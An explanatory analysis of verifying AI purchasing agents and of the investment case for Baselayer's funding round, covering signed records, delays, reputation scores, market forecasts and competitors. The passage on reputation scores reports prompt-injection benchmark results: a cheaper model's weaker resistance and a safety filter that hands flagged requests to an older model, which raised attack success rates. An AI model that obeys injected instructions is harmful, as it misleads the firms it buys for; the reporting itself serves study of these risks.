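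Action State, a start-up, released open-source tools in October 2026 that let a buyer and a seller each keep a signed history of a transaction. If the firm's history lists decking boards and the supplier's lists untreated timber, comparing the two will show where they diverged. Gillin (2026), in *Startup Action State launches tools for verifying interactions between AI agents*, reports the founder's caveat that keeping a record doesn't make its contents accurate or complete. Explaining why the agent chose the wrong boards requires more evidence. SiliconANGLE's *Agents expose the limitations of trust* (2026), a guest column, argues that ordinary security tools can establish who had permission but not which instructions and data shaped the agent's behaviour. If a web page caused the mistake, investigators would need a copy of the page as it was that day.

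**Reversal** works best before anything irreversible happens. The supplier could wait until the next morning to load an $8,000 order from a new customer, which would give the firm an evening to notice it. Once the lorry has left, a return might cost a few hundred dollars in transport, and the boards can't be returned after a carpenter has cut them. Relying on the law to undo a purchase is riskier. *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections as murky when an agent's purchase goes wrong.

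The delay and the phone call are probably more useful to the supplier than anything it could buy. They cost almost nothing and don't depend on the firm's software. Neither helps much against a fraudulent firm, so the supplier still needs the business check.

### Whether a reputation score could predict behaviour

Lenders can't know a borrower's intentions, so they use credit scores. Several projects take a similar approach to AI agents. Vouched's directory collects reports of how agents have behaved, and Shufti gives each agent a trust score. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, as the protocol that covers both an agent's identity and whether it has behaved well.

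A credit score works because people's habits change slowly, but an agent's behavior can change overnight if its operator switches to another AI model or edits its standing instructions. The agent's key stays the same, so the supplier still sees an agent with a good record. The same paper cites an evaluation of shopping agents by Allouah and colleagues, who found that what an agent bought depended strongly on its underlying model.

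Operators have good reasons to switch models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than its predecessor for most requests, but is less resistant to prompt injection than the larger Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. A software company that rents agents to builders for $50 a month could save a lot by moving the agents from Opus to Haiku, and the supplier would not know.

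The model can change during a task. When one of Anthropic's safety filters flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possibly concerning hacking or biology, an older model answers it instead. This happened in about 16% of attempts in the browser test, and those attempts account for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time when an older model took over and under 1% of the time when it didn't. The filter may have picked out the harder cases, and the substitution made no difference on the benchmark of known attacks. Still, a single score for "the agent" in the browser test would have averaged two very different success rates.

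Even without such switches, a score has to be based on many orders. As a rule of thumb, if an agent completes *n* orders without a fault, we can be 95% confident that its true fault rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that fewer than one order in 1,000 goes wrong would therefore take 3,000 faultless orders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement for Fable 5.1 about ten weeks after Fable 5.1 was released. In that time, an agent that places 20 orders a week would complete 200, which even if all were faultless would show only that its fault rate is below 1.5%, and the count would have to restart with the new model.

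A score for each version of a widely used agent is more realistic, because an agent used by thousands of firms could reach 3,000 orders in a day. But each firm gives the agent its own instructions and its own access to files and mailboxes. The thousands of clean orders would come from other firms' setups, and the building firm might have left its bank login in a folder the agent can open.

An old score may not hold for a new version of a model, because upgrades don't improve everything at once. The best argument for carrying the score over is that new models are usually better, so the old score would just be too pessimistic. The known attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, down from 6.5% against Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as much less likely than recent ones to exceed its boundaries or take actions that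 are hard to reverse. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test while refusing malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared, a trade-off that a single number would hide.

Fraudsters can also earn a good score on purpose. A firm could have its agent place 30 orders of $100, pay each bill on time, sell the goods for most of what they cost, and then order $8,000 of timber on credit with no plan to pay. The agent would have a perfect record when it placed that last order, because it had done nothing wrong until then. Card companies and trade suppliers have seen human buyers do this for decades.

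A score would be more useful if it applied to the operator, which changes more slowly than its software. An operator's record could show whether it tests new models before switching, announces changes, and pays when its agent makes a mistake. This would help the supplier decide how much to risk, though it wouldn't predict whether a particular order is right. The supplier might, for example, ship up to $4,000 on an established operator's signed orders, drop the limit to $1,000 whenever the operator changes the model, and restore it after 300 orders without a fault, since the fault rate is then probably below 1%.

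## The investment case for agent verification

A supplier can limit its losses on an AI agent's order by delaying it overnight and making a phone call, both of which are nearly free. An investor in agent verification has to believe that many businesses will want more protection than that and will pay for it.

Baselayer's investors haven't published a complete argument for the round, so the version here is a reconstruction. It has four premises:

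1. Agents will do a large volume of business.
2. The businesses that receive agents' requests will pay to know who is behind them.
3. They will buy this from an independent company, even though card networks, big software companies and free standards offer alternatives.
4. Baselayer's records on businesses give it an advantage over other independent companies.

M13, the lead investor, came close to stating the first two in *The new rails of Agentic Commerce* (2026), an essay from seven months before the round. It predicts that shopping by agents will eventually create trillions of dollars of value, and that merchants will need a way to check that an agent is authorised to buy. M13 hedges on the third, seeing room for start-ups but considering Shopify, Stripe, Google, Meta and OpenAI well placed. The essay makes no case for Baselayer and gives Skyfire as its example of a company that lets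 agents prove who they are.

### How much business agents do

The best-known forecast is an October 2025 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that agents could account for $3 trillion to $5 trillion of consumer retail sales worldwide by 2030. This includes sales that agents help to arrange as well as purchases they complete by themselves. Online shops now sell a little over $6 trillion of goods a year, so McKinsey's range is about half to four-fifths of current online sales.

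Other forecasts are far lower. In *Agentic Commerce*, Vatsa (2026) cites both McKinsey's range and a projection of $218 billion for about the same date from the research firm Mordor Intelligence. The two forecasts differ by a factor of at least 14, so they probably don't measure the same thing. In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Socure's chief executive, Johnny Ayers (2026), seems to be giving the size of the market for agents themselves, not the value of what they buy.

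Actual use is much smaller, though the figures are incomplete. In December 2025 Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, on a network that handles roughly 700 million payments a day. A few months earlier, Alan Du of PayPal Ventures told Fortune (2025) that agents' activity was "very small and experimental". Du's firm was investing in the field, so he had no obvious reason to understate it.

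Those figures are about a year old, and consumer agents have spread quickly since. CNA reported in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Meta's agent, Muse, in a month and a half. But some of them may never have let Muse buy anything. Even if 10 million people each had it spend $50 a week, the total would be $26 billion a year, less than 1% of the low end of McKinsey's range.

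Growth in web traffic is also weak evidence that agents are making purchases. M13 reports that visits to merchants' sites from AI models rose by about 700% over a year in the 2025 holiday season, but acknowledges that most of those visitors were people who had used an assistant for research and then decided for themselves. Fortune (2026) cites Gartner's projection that 40% of companies' applications will include agents by the end of 2026. That projection is weak evidence of purchases too, because an application can include an agent that never places an order.

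Agents will probably do a lot of business, but nobody has good evidence that it will be worth trillions of dollars by 2030. The kind of business they do matters more to Baselayer than its total value.

### Whether anyone will pay to know who is behind an agent

A check is worth roughly the losses it prevents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of first orders on credit are fraudulent, that each fraud costs the supplier $8,000 and that a check catches 90% of them. The check then saves an average of $72 an order, far more than its $2 price.

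Now suppose a shop sells $100 headphones to agents that pay by card, and one order in 1,000 is fraudulent. The same check would save the shop an average of 9 cents an order, so it wouldn't be worth $2.

McKinsey's forecast and M13's essay are mostly about consumer purchases. A product that verifies businesses is more useful when an agent buys goods for a company, applies for a loan or opens an account. A large consumer market would therefore help Baselayer less than the forecast suggests, unless business purchases grow too.

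Even for the timber, much of the $72 might come from the ordinary check on the building firm, which the supplier can already buy. An agent credential adds protection against impostors, but a five-minute phone call by someone earning $30 an hour gives much the same protection for $2.50. The credential's main advantage is speed, because an agent that can get an answer from a competitor in two seconds may not wait for a phone call.

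Companies do pay for identity checks. According to ID Tech's *Socure Takes Growth Investment at $5.2B Valuation*, Socure reported annual recurring revenue of $364 million in mid-2026, up 63% from a year earlier. It has just over 3,000 customers, so each pays about $120,000 a year on average. Socure also reported that existing customers were spending a third more than a year earlier, which would account for about half the growth. These figures cover Socure's whole business, so they don't show how much anyone pays for checks on agents.

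M13 claims that Baselayer has helped financial institutions stop over $1 billion in fraud losses. If so, banks have a good reason to keep buying its business checks. But such a figure depends heavily on how the losses are counted. If it included every application that a bank rejected after a flag, it would also count honest firms, which outnumbered the frauds by more than five to one in the earlier example.

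There is much less evidence that anyone pays for agent checks specifically, and most of it comes from companies that sell them. Vouched told SiliconANGLE (2026) that agents make up between 0.5% and 16% of the traffic its customers receive. A business that knows its share could still decide not to pay for checks, and a site where one visit in 200 comes from an agent might well do so.

Surveys are even less useful here. Digital Transactions' *Proof and Enigma Take on Agentic Trust with a Certificate Program* (2026) cites a YouGov poll, commissioned by the payment software company ACI Worldwide, in which 19% of adult consumers trusted agents to follow instructions when making everyday purchases. The respondents were shoppers, who wouldn't be buying the verification checks, and their worry was about whether agents would follow instructions, which a credential doesn't address.

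It also isn't obvious who would pay. Activant Capital, an investment firm, considers identity a harder problem than getting agents to the checkout because it involves parties with conflicting incentives. If the software company that rents out the agent pays for the credentials, Baselayer could make money and the investment could succeed even if the premise is false and no supplier ever pays.

### Whether they will buy it from an independent company

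In ordinary shopping, card networks are the most serious competitors to independent verification companies. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* describes the company's Agent Pay alongside similar schemes from Visa and American Express. Merchants already have agreements to accept these networks' cards, so the networks could add agent verification to that service. An independent company would have to persuade each merchant to sign another contract and install more software.

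The networks have less to offer when no card is involved, as with trade credit or a new bank account. Proof suggests also using its business credentials to sign requests to change the bank details a company has on file for a vendor. Criminals already impersonate vendors to redirect payments, so companies might buy this protection even if agents never became common.

Large identity and security companies, including Okta, Palo Alto Networks and Wiz, are also building tools to govern agents, according to Fortune. Jake Storm of the venture firm Felicis, who led both funding rounds of the start-up Runlayer, argues that this leaves room for a neutral supplier. He calls it "a Switzerland business" because companies will use agents from several developers and won't want one of those developers to control them all.

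Runlayer controls a company's own agents, but the argument for neutrality seems stronger for checks between companies. A supplier has little reason to trust an AI developer to vouch for its own paying customers. However, neutrality doesn't set a start-up apart from Okta, which doesn't make the leading AI models either. Storm also has a stake in the answer.

A non-profit can be neutral too. GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a global system of identification codes for legal entities, argues that each agent should carry proof of the organisation it acts for, the authority it has received and the limits of that authority. It says a bank or supplier can't learn what it needs to know by checking a device or a single credential. Baselayer makes a similar case. But only about three million organisations worldwide have one of GLEIF's codes, many because financial rules require it, and a small building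 firm probably isn't among them.

Free standards such as KYA-OS still require somebody to check the firm, but they let suppliers switch to a cheaper issuer. Proof's x401, an open protocol that lets websites ask agents for their credentials and authorisation, is meant to work with any issuer. Vatsa counts six competing protocols now in use, and a supplier might pay a company to handle all six.

Banks could also build verification into their accounts. Catena Labs has applied for a national bank charter and gives agents a financial identity linked to a responsible person or business, according to Bankless' *Circle Co-Founder Raise $30M to Build Banks for Agents*. If the building firm's agent paid from such an account, the bank would already have checked the firm and could vouch for it. Suppliers would have less need for Baselayer, though the bank might become a Baselayer customer.

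The premise therefore looks weak for card purchases and more plausible for credit, accounts and changes to bank details. An independent company doesn't have to win the whole market, but its share may be much smaller than the forecasts for shopping imply.

### Whether Baselayer's records give it an advantage

Much of Baselayer's data on businesses comes from state registers and tax records, which its rivals can also use. Enigma, which supplies the business data for Proof's credentials, has extensive records of its own, covering more than 100 million American legal entities and 75 million individuals. Baselayer's figure is 33 million active businesses. The two counts aren't comparable, since a count of legal entities may include companies that stopped trading years ago.

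The fraud reports that lenders share through Baselayer, and its record of who has applied where, are harder to copy. A rival can buy a state register this week, but it would have to persuade hundreds of lenders to report their losses. Ayers offered some outside support for this when Socure and Baselayer announced their partnership, singling out Baselayer's "consortium data" as what it added to Socure's platform (Socure, 2025). However, a chief executive announcing a partnership has a reason to praise the partner's data.

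Baselayer's lead in business records helps it check businesses, but may matter little for verifying the links between a business, its staff and its agent. Proof has experience with such links from years of checking people who sign documents.

Baselayer's existing customers are a more definite advantage. Banks and lenders already send it their applications, so it can offer them an agent check without finding new buyers. They also lose a lot when they approve the wrong applicant. Suppliers and online shops are a different market, where Baselayer's bank customers help only as references.

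### Socure as a partner and a rival

Socure can bring customers to Baselayer, but it also sells competing products. The partnership began in August 2025, when Socure built Baselayer's checks into RiskOS, the platform where Socure's customers set up their risk decisions. The companies claimed that together they reached about 40% of the American financial services market, a share that could include institutions that used only one of them.

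The arrangement gives Baselayer access to customers it might struggle to win alone. Riley (2026), in *Socure raises $156M at $5.2B valuation and acquires AI startup Fravity*, reports that the five largest American banks and more than 600 financial technology companies use Socure. A bank that already runs RiskOS can add Baselayer without building a new connection.

Socure can replace Baselayer almost as easily. Socure's *Business Onboarding with RiskOS* lists Baselayer beside its competitors Middesk, Kyckr and Markaaz, and Socure's own products. Biometric Update reported that by October 2025, two months after its partnership with Baselayer began, Socure had a tool that compiles public data into company profiles for KYB checks, and a separate partnership with Markaaz. In January 2026 Ayers called for a Know Your Agent framework. If Socure sells one, it will compete with the product Baselayer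 launched in September.

Socure also has far more money. On 27 August 2026, less than four weeks before Baselayer's announcement, it raised $156 million at a valuation of $5.2 billion. Summit Partners led the investment, and Goldman Sachs Alternatives, Wells Fargo and Docusign took part. Some of the money bought shares from employees, and some paid for Fravity, whose software gathers documents, screens names against watchlists and drafts a summary for the human reviewer. KYB checks are among its first uses at Socure. Fravity's software still needs business records, so it could bring Baselayer more work, but Socure would control more of the process around those records.

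Matt Thompson of Socure invested in Baselayer's round. The published lists include him but not his employer, which suggests he invested personally. Someone at Socure is well placed to judge Baselayer's data, so his investment is a mildly good sign about the existing product. It doesn't commit Socure to keep using Baselayer or to stay out of its market.

### How the round compares with others

Investors have put similar or larger sums into other companies that work on agents' identity and permissions. Keycard has raised $38 million, with $8 million in a seed round and $30 million in a Series A (Sacra, *Keycard*). NewCore, which is taking on Microsoft and Okta, raised $66 million (Dina, *NewCore raises $66m to give AI agents an identity*, 2026). Sapiom raised $35 million in a Series A, the same amount as Baselayer (PYMNTS, *Sapiom Secures $35 Million to Help Companies Control AI Agent Costs*,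 2026).

| Company | Amount | Date | What it checks or controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baselayer | $35M | September 2026 | The business and person behind an agent |
| Keycard | $38M in two rounds | Latest in October 2025 | Which systems an agent may use |
| NewCore | $66M | June 2026 | Identities of a company's employees and agents |
| Sapiom | $35M | August 2026 | What an agent may buy and spend |
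| Bay | $50M | November 2026 | Each action an agent is about to take |

Zenity, which raised $125 million, and Raindrop, which raised $35 million, also serve companies that run AI agents. Zenity sells security controls for the agents, and Raindrop monitors them for failures.

None of these companies is a close rival to Baselayer. The building firm or its software company might buy from Bay or NewCore to control its own agent, but the supplier would still need to find out whether the building firm exists. Sapiom and Keycard come closer, because their customers' agents deal with outside services. Sapiom's founder told Okta that the company combines identity with wallets, spending rules and payment. *Investing in Keycard*, by Lackey, Li and colleagues (2025), explains their firm's investment by arguing that today's identity systems suit people clicking buttons, not thousands of agents that need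 new permissions every few seconds. That argument is for managing permissions, which a company can badly need even if it has no interest in state registers.

Baselayer competes more directly with Proof, Enigma, Shufti, Vouched, Skyfire and Catena Labs. Sumsub, another identity-checking company, joined them in January 2026 with a product that links an agent to a verified person, according to SecurityBrief's *Sumsub unveils AI tool tying agents to human users* (2026).

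Some investors have backed more than one approach. Acrew Capital led Keycard's Series A and co-led the $30 million round for Catena Labs, and Andreessen Horowitz invested in both companies. These investors evidently expect agents to need some kind of identity, but they don't have to know which kind will succeed.

The market forecasts quoted alongside such rounds deserve some suspicion. Fortune puts spending on security for AI agents at $55 billion in 2026, rising to $888 billion by 2035, and spending on all agentic AI at $201.9 billion in 2026. If the $201.9 billion includes security, companies are spending more than a quarter of their agent budgets on it, which is hard to believe when many of the suppliers have only just raised their first large rounds.

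### What the money says about investors' expectations

An investor can rationally back a company that will probably fail. Suppose M13 thought each of the four premises had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others. There would be only a 24% chance that all four were true. But if success paid ten times the investment and failure paid nothing, the average return would still be 2.4 times the investment. Investors could therefore have joined the $35 million round even if they expected the agent product to disappoint.

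They might also do well without it. NewCore's investors put in $66 million at a $300 million valuation, which bought them about a fifth of the company. If Baselayer's investors also got a fifth for their $35 million, the company was valued at $175 million. It would have to be worth $1.75 billion for them to make ten times their money, ignoring any shares it issues later. Socure is valued at about 14 times its recurring revenue. At that ratio, Baselayer would need revenue of roughly $122 million a year, a third of what Socure has now.

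Reaching $122 million would take about 1,000 customers who each paid as much as Socure's do. M13 says Baselayer serves more than 2,300 financial institutions, though many may come through partners and pay much less. Getting there from ordinary business checks alone would be difficult but possible, and verifying agents would be a second way to do it. The four premises support only the agent product, so the investment as a whole could pay off even if one of them is false.

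Investors usually see a company's accounts and customer contracts before they buy a large stake, so the round is modest evidence that Baselayer's existing business is healthy. It is much weaker evidence that the agent product is good, because investors can learn from those documents whether customers pay and renew, but not how many impostors obtain a credential or how many honest firms fail the check.
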